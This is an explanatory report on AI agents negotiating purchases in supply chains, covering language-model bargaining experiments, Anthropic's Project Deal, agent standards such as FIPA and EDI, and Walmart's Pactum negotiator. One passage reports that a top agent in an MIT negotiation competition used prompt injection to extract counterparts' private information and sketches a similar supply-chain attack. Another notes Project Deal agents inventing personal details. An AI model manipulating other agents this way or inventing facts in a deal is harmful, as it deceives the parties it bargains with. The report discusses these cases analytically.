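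Buyers nevertheless told the truth about their demand in about half of their turns, including those with high demand, who had a reason to hide it. This probably did them little harm, because a seller could usually tell high-demand from low-demand buyers by the quantity in the opening offer. High-demand buyers opened by asking for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6. The information in these offers may be one reason why the messages added so little.

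The experiment also does not test the main advantage that people claim for conversation, which is that agents can raise terms that have no field. Quantity and payment were the only terms, and both had fields, so the agents had no others, such as trays or next month's cells, to bring up. Liang and Xu compared structured offers with and without conversation, so their results do not show what happens when agents state the price in free text.

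### Bargaining rules and a checker on top of A2A

In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao included a version with no fields. Two agents divided 100 units of good A and 100 units of good B. In the standard version of the task, each unit of A is worth 2 points to the first agent and 1 to the second, and the values are reversed for B. Giving all of A to the first agent and all of B to the second produces the maximum total of 400 points. Splitting both goods evenly looks fair but produces only 300, or 75% of the maximum.

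The agents negotiated under three conditions. In the first, they talked freely, aiming for a division that both accepted. In the second, they followed Albayaydh and Zhao's bargaining rules for A2A. The third added a checker, a program between the agents that returned any message that broke a rule. Albayaydh and Zhao ran each condition 30 times on each of two small open models from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout.

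| Model | Condition | Agreements | Average efficiency of agreements | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | free conversation | 90.0% | 75.3% | 10.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rules | 100.0% | 75.8% | 15.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | rules and checker | 100.0% | 78.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | free conversation | 93.3% | 76.1% | 9.3 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | rules | 100.0% | 83.5% | 6.6 points |
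| Llama 4 Scout | rules and checker | 100.0% | 82.8% | 5.8 points |

The structured methods had perfect agreement rates, but the samples are too small to show that structure makes agreement more likely. Llama 4 Scout reached agreement in all 30 trials with rules and in 28 of 30 free conversations. If the two methods were equally reliable, both failures would fall in the free conversations about a quarter of the time. Thirty successes in a row do not prove that the rules are reliable either, since a method that fails one time in twenty would produce them about a fifth of the time.

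Llama 3.1 8B appeared to fail to reach agreement in three free conversations. Albayaydh and Zhao read the transcripts and found that two had ended in real agreements, which their software had missed because it only recognized "ACCEPT" on a line of its own. In one, the agent stated the agreed division clearly but never used the word, and in the other, it wrote the word on the same line as the division. Counting these two as agreements brings the agreement rate to about 97%. In the third conversation, the agent wrote "ACCEPT" after its own counter-proposal, so it was unclear what it had accepted.

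The missed agreements are a real drawback of free conversation, although they also make the comparison of success rates less reliable. Both agents treated the deal as agreed, but the program that had to record it did not detect an agreement.

The efficiency results are better evidence for structure, but only for one model. The rules raised Llama 4 Scout's average efficiency from 76.1% to 83.5%, a difference too large to attribute to chance. They had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which stayed near the 75% that an even split gives. However, the agents that talked freely were also not prompted to look for trades across the two goods, so the improvement might come as much from better instructions as from the message format.

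Albayaydh and Zhao's main claim for the checker is that it made outcomes less variable with both models. It cut the standard deviation substantially for Llama 3.1 8B, from 15.2 points to 8.3. For Llama 4 Scout, the standard deviation fell from 6.6 to 5.8, a difference that often arises by chance in 30 trials. The checker raised average efficiency by 2.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it by 0.7 for Llama 4 Scout, but neither change is distinguishable from zero.

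The checker could only enforce rules that a program can test. It could reject a reply with the wrong turn number, but not a misleading argument in a correctly formatted message. Albayaydh and Zhao did not measure how much the checker added to the time or cost of each negotiation.

They also ran a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The best strategy in such an auction is to bid what the goods are worth to you, since your bid affects whether you win but not what you pay. The three bidders valued the item at 40, 65 and 90, and each model took part in 30 auctions with the rules and the checker in place. With both models, the bidder with the highest value won every time. But Llama 4 Scout's winning bid was exactly 90 in all 30 auctions, while Llama 3.1 8B's ranged from 75 to 100 and was 90 only once.

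This difference did no harm because the nearest rival valued the item at 65. If a rival had bid 80, a bidder that offered 75 would have lost an item worth 90. If a rival had bid 95, a bidder that offered 100 would have won and paid more than the item was worth. A company that checked only who won would not notice the problem until its agent met a closer competitor. The auction shows that agents may not follow the best strategy under a well-designed rule. It does not show whether structure helps them follow it, because the auction had no free-conversation version for comparison.

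In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs among themselves at the lowest total cost, and all three had to accept exactly the same assignment within six rounds. Albayaydh and Zhao completed 24 trials before they ran out of their daily allowance of model calls, and the agents agreed in only one, at 52.2% efficiency. Because of a programming mistake, the agents in the intended free-conversation version received the same strict formatting instructions as the others. The result therefore provides little evidence on whether conversation or structure works better, though it suggests that small models struggle when three parties must agree. A plant needs such an agreement whenever it has to match cells from one supplier with backlights from another.

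### What free conversation does at larger scale

The largest experiment did not include a version with structured offers. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents bargained in ordinary language over a chair, a rental contract and a job offer, and each negotiated with every other agent. The 2025 version of the paper reports 180,098 negotiations, and the version published in 2026 reports 182,812, according to Liang and Xu.

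Vaccaro and colleagues had a language model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness about one's own interests. Warm agents earned more overall because they reached deals more often, but in negotiations over several issues they earned fewer points per deal than cold agents. Dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their conversations ran longer, and longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

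Style therefore affects results when agents bargain in words. But the participants chose how warm their agents should be, and those who wrote warm agents may also have written better instructions in other ways, so the competition does not prove that warmth itself caused the extra deals. It is also unclear how far the result applies to a purchase like Liang and Xu's, where the flagship models reached a deal every time, with or without words.

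One of the agents that claimed the most value in the competition used prompt injection, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where most of the researchers work. Prompt injection is text written so that another model treats it as an instruction, and the agent used it to try to get its counterparts to reveal their private information. Cell plant 03 could send a similar message to try to get module plant 05's agent to reveal the highest price it may pay. Structured offers largely avoid this danger because an agent that can send only a quantity and a payment cannot include such text.

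Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows that free conversation can produce deals that would not fit a form with fields for an item and a price. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings on an internal message board, with no human approval and no set protocol. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. One agent offered a day out with its owner's dog, and another accepted. The same conversation also contained invented details, including one agent's claim that it had just moved house.

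Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which nobody exchanged goods. In two of the four runs, Anthropic randomly gave each participant either the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Participants rated the fairness of the deals almost the same with either model, so the people with weaker agents apparently did not notice the disadvantage. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once Anthropic allowed for the higher prices those sellers had asked for from the start. Vaccaro and colleagues did find an effect of dominance, perhaps because they ran far more negotiations, which made small effects easier to detect.

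Liang and Xu summarise three other studies that deal directly with supply chains. Yang Chen and Rihuan Huang (2026) had human retailers bargain with suppliers that ran on language models. The suppliers behaved much as human suppliers do, but they bargained stably only when the researchers gave them guidance on the lowest profit to accept. Kirshner and colleagues (2026) found that language models were more inclined to agree than people, which raised the total gain but could make its division less equal. Hasija and Castillo (2025) found that agents did better as buyers than as suppliers because of how opening offers influenced the final price.

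Chen and Huang's result supports letting agents talk during purchases while a separate limit governs what they may accept. Hasija and Castillo's result may depend on the language model, since in Liang and Xu's experiment buyers did better than sellers with the Qwen models but worse with OpenAI's.

### Testing whether agents can adapt

In every clearly described experiment on purchases between companies, the product, partner and procedure stay the same throughout each negotiation. Liang and Xu vary demand and discount factors between negotiations, but never during one. Albayaydh and Zhao fix the rules at the start. Vaccaro and colleagues come closest to changing the conditions, because they tested the agents on negotiations that the instruction writers had not seen. That shows whether a set of instructions works for a new task, but nothing changes once bargaining starts. In Project Deal, agents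 could meet new buyers in the middle of a sale, but all of them were Claude agents trading on the same board.

The experiments can therefore show how well agents bargain under fixed conditions, and Liang and Xu's shows that conversation adds little there for a strong model. None of the experiments measures adaptability, which was the reason Ahn and colleagues gave for letting agents pass conversation rules to each other. The results therefore don't undermine the argument for free conversation on the grounds that supply chains keep changing.

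A test of adaptability could start from the simulated factories of the ANAC supply chain league. Researchers would give every factory the same language model and vary only how the factories communicate:

- fixed fields and the contract net, with no messages;
- fixed fields with free messages beside them;
- free messages only, with the model reading each offer from the text;
- fixed fields, plus the ability to send a partner new conversation rules.

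Halfway through the simulation, the researchers would change something without telling the agents or the people who wrote their instructions. In one set of runs, a supplier would replace a cell with a new kind that the buyer has to test before ordering. In another, a new supplier that uses "capacity" to mean its monthly output would replace one that used it to mean the amount reserved for one customer. In a third, a supplier would begin to demand a deposit before quoting. Some runs would have no change, to measure the factories' profit when nothing goes wrong.

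Since the researchers would know every factory's costs, they could calculate the first-best surplus before and after each change. They would measure how much of that surplus the factories lost, how long the factories took to recover, and how many loss-making contracts they signed. They should also compare the two companies' records of each deal, because an agent that agrees to an unfamiliar deposit has not adapted well if it thinks the deposit is refundable and the supplier does not.

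The test should also let agents create value through conversation. Suppose a supplier has to spend $10 a cell on new trays while the buyer can return old ones for $2 a cell. Reusing the trays on an order of 30 cells would save $240 for the two to share, but only if one of the agents mentions trays. Liang and Xu's game contained no gain of this kind.

The experiment would be a manageable size. To detect a fall in completed purchases from 95% to 85% with reasonable confidence, it would need about 140 negotiations for each combination of communication method and condition. Four methods, each tested with three changes and one unchanged condition, make 2,240 negotiations, about as many as in Liang and Xu's main experiment. Because negotiations within the same simulated chain affect each other, the researchers would need to spread them over many separate runs and would probably need more than 2,240.

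If the agents with fixed fields stopped buying when a supplier asked for a deposit and the others carried on, the case for free conversation or exchangeable rules would be much stronger. If the agents that only talked carried on but signed contracts that their partners interpreted differently, the results would favour keeping the fields and adding messages beside them. At least one of the changes tested should be a procedure that no real company uses, because language models have been trained on a great deal of text about deposits and samples and may handle those more easily than a rule that a supplier has just invented.

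## Whether language is what has kept agents out of supply chains

The experiments with language models start with two agents already bargaining over an order. Companies have been slow to let their agents do this, although researchers have proposed agents for supply chains since 1993. Ahn, Lee and Park blamed conversations that could not change along with products and partners. If they were right, language models should bring agents into supply chains fairly quickly, because a model can discuss a deposit or a sample without new rules. Better conversation will change much less if companies held back for other reasons.

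### What 132 papers show about adoption

The fullest evidence is a 2021 review by Xu and colleagues of published work on agents in supply chains. They found more than 200 publications from 1993 to 2020 and kept 132, leaving out pure simulations. They call the neglect of language research "a critical barrier to adoption", since many supply chain problems need conversation models that can change over time.

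The evidence that language has kept agents out of supply chains is thin. The review relies on Ahn, Lee and Park, who described this barrier while presenting a remedy for it. Its discussion of industry names no company that tried agents and gave up because the agents could not understand each other. The reasons given in its opening summary are immature technology, poor fit with companies' information systems and lack of trust in AI. According to the review, the technology is much improved since then.

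The review also reports an older list of obstacles, which Mařík and McFarlane published in 2005:

- agents cost more to deploy than a central system;
- engineers preferred central control;
- there were no agent standards for representing and exchanging knowledge between companies;
- agent systems did not scale well;
- few commercial products existed;
- companies worried about trust and security.

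Only the third item concerns language, and it is mostly about shared vocabulary.

Supply chain researchers did not make full use of the conversation models they already had. The contract net was among the most common protocols in the review, and many supply chain projects used its basic form or their own adaptations. In 1993 Tuomas Sandholm extended it in TRACONET, in which the dispatch centres of different companies traded deliveries. Its agents could bundle several tasks into one bid and back out of a contract for a penalty. In 1998 Samir Aknine added provisional bids, so that an agent could compete for several tasks at once before committing to any. With provisional bids, cell plant 03 could have offered the same 30 cells to two buyers without risking a broken promise. Xu and colleagues found that later supply chain researchers had not noticed these extensions, although both were designed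 for transport.

The citations show the same gap. The 2005 proposal by Singh, Salam and Iyer for shared web vocabularies had 75 citations in the wider literature but none from the other papers in the review. The review also mislabels KQML, a general message language, as an auction-based market protocol.

The field also lacked common test problems and agreed measures of success. One team counted messages, another timed how long agents took to agree, and a third asked experts for their opinion. Most teams built their own system and did not compare it with earlier ones. As a result, a purchasing manager could not learn from the 132 papers which protocol suited a given purchase, or whether any protocol did better than the current staff.

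Agents that work inside one company offer a partial check on the language explanation, because they do not have to communicate with outside partners. According to the review, the software firm SAP demonstrated an agent that estimates the chance of running out of stock and triggers a new order when that chance passes a threshold. Procter & Gamble then used agents in its planning through SAP's software. If language were the main obstacle, such agents should have spread much faster than agents that bargain with other companies. Nobody knows whether they did, because most supply chain software is proprietary. Xu and colleagues note that surveys of managers do not help, since managers cannot see which functions an agent performs.

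### What became of FIPA

The Swiss standards organisation FIPA began in 1996, and its members came to include Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Sun Microsystems and Fujitsu. Several toolkits adopted its standards, including JADE, which is free to use. FIPA never got the commercial support it had expected. It closed in 2005, and a standards committee of the engineering association IEEE took its place.

Researchers continued to use the standards. *Improving Supply Chain Coordination by Linking Dynamic Procurement Decision to Multi-Agent System* (2010) describes a scheme meant to dampen the bullwhip effect by letting buyers name their own price. Its designers modelled the conversations with FIPA's protocols and built a prototype on JADE, but left the full implementation for later.

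FIPA's history doesn't settle whether language is what kept agents out of supply chains. Companies ignored its free language and free tools, which could mean that they lacked something else. But FIPA defined only message types, with no vocabulary for any trade, so the lack of a complete language could still explain why companies didn't adopt agents. Business message standards from the same years are a better comparison because they did include a vocabulary.

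### EDI, RosettaNet and ebXML

Electronic data interchange (EDI) is the exchange of standard business documents between companies' computers. North American companies mostly use the X12 family of documents, and companies elsewhere mostly use EDIFACT, a United Nations standard. Companies were exchanging orders this way well before KQML existed. In X12, the later stages of the LCD purchase would take four documents.

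| Document | X12 number | From | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| purchase order | 850 | module plant 05 | orders 30 cells at 260 |
| order acknowledgement | 855 | cell plant 03 | accepts, rejects or changes the order |
| ship notice | 856 | cell plant 03 | lists what is on the truck |
| invoice | 810 | cell plant 03 | asks for 7,800 |

Each document is a form with fields in fixed positions. An order has fields for the unit of measure and the currency, which the LCD call lacked. X12 defines the forms, but the sequence in which companies send them depends mostly on ordinary business practice and what the two partners agree.

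RosettaNet, which computer and electronics companies founded in 1998, standardizes more. It divides trade into small processes, such as requesting a quote or placing an order, and specifies the roles, the documents, their order and the time allowed for a reply in each. It also publishes dictionaries of product and business terms, so a display maker doesn't need a private vocabulary like ADINS_SCM. ebXML, which the United Nations and the standards group OASIS began in 1999, is more general. A company publishes a profile of the processes and message formats it supports, much like A2A's later Agent Card, and two companies combine their profiles into an agreement.

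Large retailers, carmakers and transport companies routinely use EDI. RosettaNet has stayed mostly within electronics and chip making. Few companies adopted all of ebXML, but its messaging part survives in AS4, the format many European companies and governments use to exchange electronic invoices over the Peppol network.

Huhns, Stephens and Ivezic (2002), in *Automating Supply-Chain Management*, pointed out that the purchase order specifications of the time did not cover what a company should do if it got no answer, which could mean that the supplier was not interested or that the order had been lost. RosettaNet's time limits solve part of this problem, because the sender knows when to try again.

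Huhns and colleagues worked with a scenario that Ford had written for a group standardising business documents. Ford orders from the suppliers Jarvis and Lubetec and from a logistics company. Jarvis accepts, reports a shipment and then refuses to go on, so Ford orders from another company, Greenfield. The episode takes fourteen messages, each a standard document or a refusal. Huhns and colleagues also found that a purchase order contains two requests, one to supply the goods and one to report when they ship, so a supplier may properly answer it twice. They wrote software that turned the sequence of documents into state machines for agents and added responses to missed deadlines, such as a reminder when a payment is late. They judged the approach feasible but had not deployed it.

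*Using Business Process Specifications and Agents to Integrate a Scenario-Driven Supply Chain* (Jeong, Cho and colleagues, 2002) also has agents exchange messages in an order that the partners set beforehand. It uses Petri nets to describe how each company's own software would react to the messages. Agents can therefore work with fixed documents, at least in theory, but they lose the freedom to add a step.

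### The cost of adding a partner

Fixed documents cost little to send but a lot to set up. Two companies have to agree which optional fields they will use and what their codes mean. Each then has to connect the documents to its own planning system, arrange a secure link and test the result. In their review, Xu and colleagues describe a 2002 design in which an agent converts a manufacturer's data into a common format and the supplier's agent converts it again. A change to either company's system can break the connection. They also report that Giannakis and Louis found in 2016 that only large organisations could afford to turn their systems into collaborative ones, so small suppliers missed the benefits.

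Suppose each new connection takes five working days in total. A company that buys the same parts from 20 large suppliers would spend 100 days connecting to them, which is worthwhile over thousands of orders. A retailer connecting to 2,000 small suppliers would need 10,000 days, or about 45 years of one person's work, for contracts that may come up once a year.

Companies paid this cost because a rigid format was useful to them. An order that always has the same fields can go straight into a production plan without anyone interpreting it. That counts against Ahn, Lee and Park's view that fixed sequences keep supply chains from automating, at least for orders, shipments and invoices, which repeat.

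People have usually settled the price before the first order goes out, but the document standards also cover part of the bargaining. X12 has a request for quotation (840) and a response to it (843), which together cover the first round of the contract net. Module plant 05's call and cell plant 03's bid could have been sent as these two forms, so a plain exchange of bids did not require a better language. The forms do not help with the cell plant's offer of cheaper cells in return for empty trays.

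EDI partners also normally sign a paper agreement before they exchange any messages. It establishes that an electronic order counts as an order and settles the companies' authority to bind each other, which a standard message format could not do.

### A meat supply chain run by agents

Xu, Mak and colleagues (2023), in *On Implementing Autonomous Supply Chains*, built a prototype agent system around a made-up wholesaler, the Cambridge Meat Company, which buys from meat suppliers and sells to restaurants. The system has one agent each for a supplier, the wholesaler, a logistics company and administration, two for retailers, and two for the carriers that do the driving. The agents write their messages in FIPA ACL.

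The wholesaler's agent searches a directory for suppliers, negotiates an order under the contract net and chooses a delivery option. The logistics agent then picks an eligible carrier at random. In this design, agents use the contract net with partners they don't know. Partners that trust each other, such as the logistics company and its regular carriers, use a plain web request and response.

The meat was imaginary, so the researchers got delivery data by fixing a sensor and a phone to a bicycle and riding it between places in Cambridge, recording temperature, humidity, light and position every five seconds. The wholesaler accepted an order if it had enough stock and the price was above its expected price, and otherwise rejected it. The wholesaler's own purchases involved no competing bids because the system had only one supplier.

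Xu and colleagues give the language explanation some support. They say that the contract net may not be adequate for complex real trade, and put better languages for messages and content first among their plans, followed by protocols for bargaining over several terms. But their agents completed purchases in FIPA ACL, and a better language would not fix the prototype's other gaps. It left out payment and planning, could not adapt to disruptions, and did not fully deal with security, privacy or trust.

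The prototype cannot show how much language matters between independent companies, because one team wrote all the agents on one toolkit. The agents therefore shared a vocabulary from the start, which real trading partners do not. Xu and colleagues say adoption has also been slow because most earlier projects tested their agents on research platforms that work poorly with the software companies already own.

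### Walmart's negotiator and the people who answer it

The best-known commercial system is made by Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand wanted to remove the human from at least one side of a negotiation, according to Fortune (2021). Walmart uses Pactum's program on its own side, and the other side has been a person.

Remko Van Hoek and Mary Lacity studied automated purchasing at dozens of organisations for *Procurement in the Age of Automation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2023). Before Walmart's chatbot negotiates, the company's buyers decide which suppliers to approach and which trade-offs are acceptable, such as a discount in return for earlier payment, or 60 days' written notice before Walmart ends a contract. The chatbot then presents alternatives to a person who represents the supplier. It cannot agree to anything the buyers did not allow for.

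Pactum uses language models mostly behind the scenes. According to an IEEE Spectrum article excerpted by Human Progress, the models gather information and identify vendors but do not write new clauses. The chatbot sends perhaps three sets of terms, which the vendor accepts or rejects, and more negotiation may follow a rejection. This is close to a structured offer with a friendly message attached. According to the article's headline, bots could soon negotiate on both sides.

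The reported results are good, though they come from the companies involved and the figures vary.

| Reported in | Result at Walmart |
|---|---|
| 2023, by Pactum | average savings of 3%, with 2,000 suppliers in negotiation at once |
| 2023, by Van Hoek and Lacity | average savings of 7% to 10% |
| 2023, in supplier surveys | 67% found the system easy to use and 83% liked being able to make a counter-offer |

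The first row comes from the Fox Business article *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*, which also cites a Bloomberg report that about 75% of suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator. At the time, Walmart used the chatbot to buy equipment, not the goods it sells. Buyers had generally given such suppliers standard terms without negotiating, so part of the savings probably comes from negotiating at all, which extra buyers could also have done at a higher cost.

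Walmart has since gone further. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that the company's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval. Procurement Magazine (2026) describes Walmart's use of Pactum as large-scale, covering payment terms and price discounts. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* listed Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone as using AI negotiators at scale, with binding contracts.

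When a person negotiates for the supplier, the supplier needs no agent, ontology or connection to its planning system. The person can also read an offer in any wording and ask what "capacity" means. The success of one-sided bots therefore fits the view that language between agents was a real difficulty and that Pactum avoided it. It fits equally well with the view that suppliers had no reason to build agents of their own.

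### Weighing the rival explanations

Electronic auctions help separate these explanations, because they need almost no language. Suppliers type in prices under published rules, and software ranks the prices. Maersk, the Danish shipping company, runs a related procedure for requesting quotes. Its software replies to a bid with a colour that suppliers can understand without an ontology: green for competitive, amber for close and red for neither.

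Van Hoek and Lacity write that auction software had been around for a while without being widely adopted, and they found that people's worries held it back. Department heads feared being stuck with the cheapest supplier and shoddy goods, buyers thought the software might replace them, and new suppliers suspected that the auction was only a way to get a lower price from the existing one. In 2009, Maersk's head of procurement required buyers to consider auctions and gave each of them a yearly target. By June 2023 the company had run more than 10,000, and Walmart had used auctions for 65% of its indirect spending in 2022. Auctions spread at these companies because managers worked to win people over, without any change in the language.

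Trusting an agent to make good deals is different from giving it authority to bind a company, which means deciding which deals it may close and who answers for a bad one. Revilla and Saenz note that the company is responsible if an AI tool makes a mistake. Maersk has a human expert approve the final agreement, while Walmart lets its system close some deals alone. Pactum's *Capture savings* tells customers to set rules and limits before launch, and the program passes anything outside them to staff. According to PYMNTS, companies in 2026 still had not settled how much authority software should have.

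Companies seem to trust negotiating agents more as they gain experience with them. Bao (2026), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, reports an interview with Vladimir Keil, head of the purchasing start-up Lio, who says that no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, staff approve each round on purchases of $10,000 or $20,000. Customers later give the agent more freedom, on purchases of tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Lio always keeps a specialist involved in supply contracts worth hundreds of millions. Keil is selling the product, but his account gives no reason to think that customers were waiting for the agent to use language better. Revilla and Saenz likewise report that adoption at Dell and Walmart grew once the tools showed how they reached decisions.

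A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on the Walmart and Maersk pilots lists the difficulty of maintaining relationships with suppliers who want personal contact, and the need to fit the tool into each company's wider plans for its systems.

There is also a strong case that the difficulty of integrating agents with company systems has kept them out. Keil estimates that about 80% of purchasing work happens outside a company's planning system. An order for $8,000 of aluminium may have 30 meetings, 500 emails and 20 spreadsheets behind it. In the same interview Seema Amble, a partner at the venture capital firm a16z, describes a large company that tried to build its own system for collecting payments. It gave up after months because its data were poor and matching records across several planning systems cost too much. Language models can read emails and spreadsheets,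 though, so they may help agents into supply chains more by making sense of a company's own records than by talking to its suppliers.

Walmart's latest step also points toward authority and trust. In October 2026 it opened its shops to outside agents that buy for consumers. *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026) announces profiles for the agents, a gateway and a set of terms, and lists transparency, security and control among the aims. These measures control access to the shop, and shopping at a listed price needs little conversation, but they suggest what a large company wants in place before it deals with other people's software.

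On this evidence, language looks like a real obstacle that most companies have not yet reached. Problems with integration, authority and trust stop projects earlier, often before there is a second agent to negotiate with. Language would matter more once both sides had agents, and the difficulty would then be mostly with vocabulary.

### Evidence that would separate them

The explanations make different predictions about where agents should spread first.

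| Main obstacle | Agents should spread first where |
|---|---|
| language | companies already share a vocabulary, as RosettaNet's members do |
| integration | purchasing records are complete and sit in one system |
| authority | the company has written limits and a named person who answers for errors |
| trust | the same managers have watched the agent make many small deals |

Records of abandoned projects would help answer the question, but companies rarely publish them. If most pilots ended while programmers were still connecting the planning system, language can't have stopped them. If they ended after the agents were trading but kept misreading each other's terms, that would support Ahn, Lee and Park. The timing of adoption could also help. Language models now read and write trade documents well, so if language was the main barrier, purchases with agents on both sides should become common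 soon, even at companies that have changed nothing else.

A buyer could also run a trial by dividing similar suppliers at random into five groups. The first would see no change. The second would get free conversation in place of a menu of offers, the third a ready-made link to its order system, the fourth a signed statement of which offers bind the buyer, and the fifth a record of how earlier deals had turned out. The buyer would then count the purchases in each group that finished without staff stepping in. Some of the suppliers would need agents of their own, because a person would work around most problems of language and so hide them.

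Such a trial need not be slow, since Pactum offers pilots of around 150 negotiations that start within two to four weeks. But dividing 150 negotiations into five groups of 30 would make the groups too small. If half of the purchases normally finished without staff, a trial with groups of that size would detect a rise to 80% about seven times in ten, and would nearly always miss a rise to 60%.
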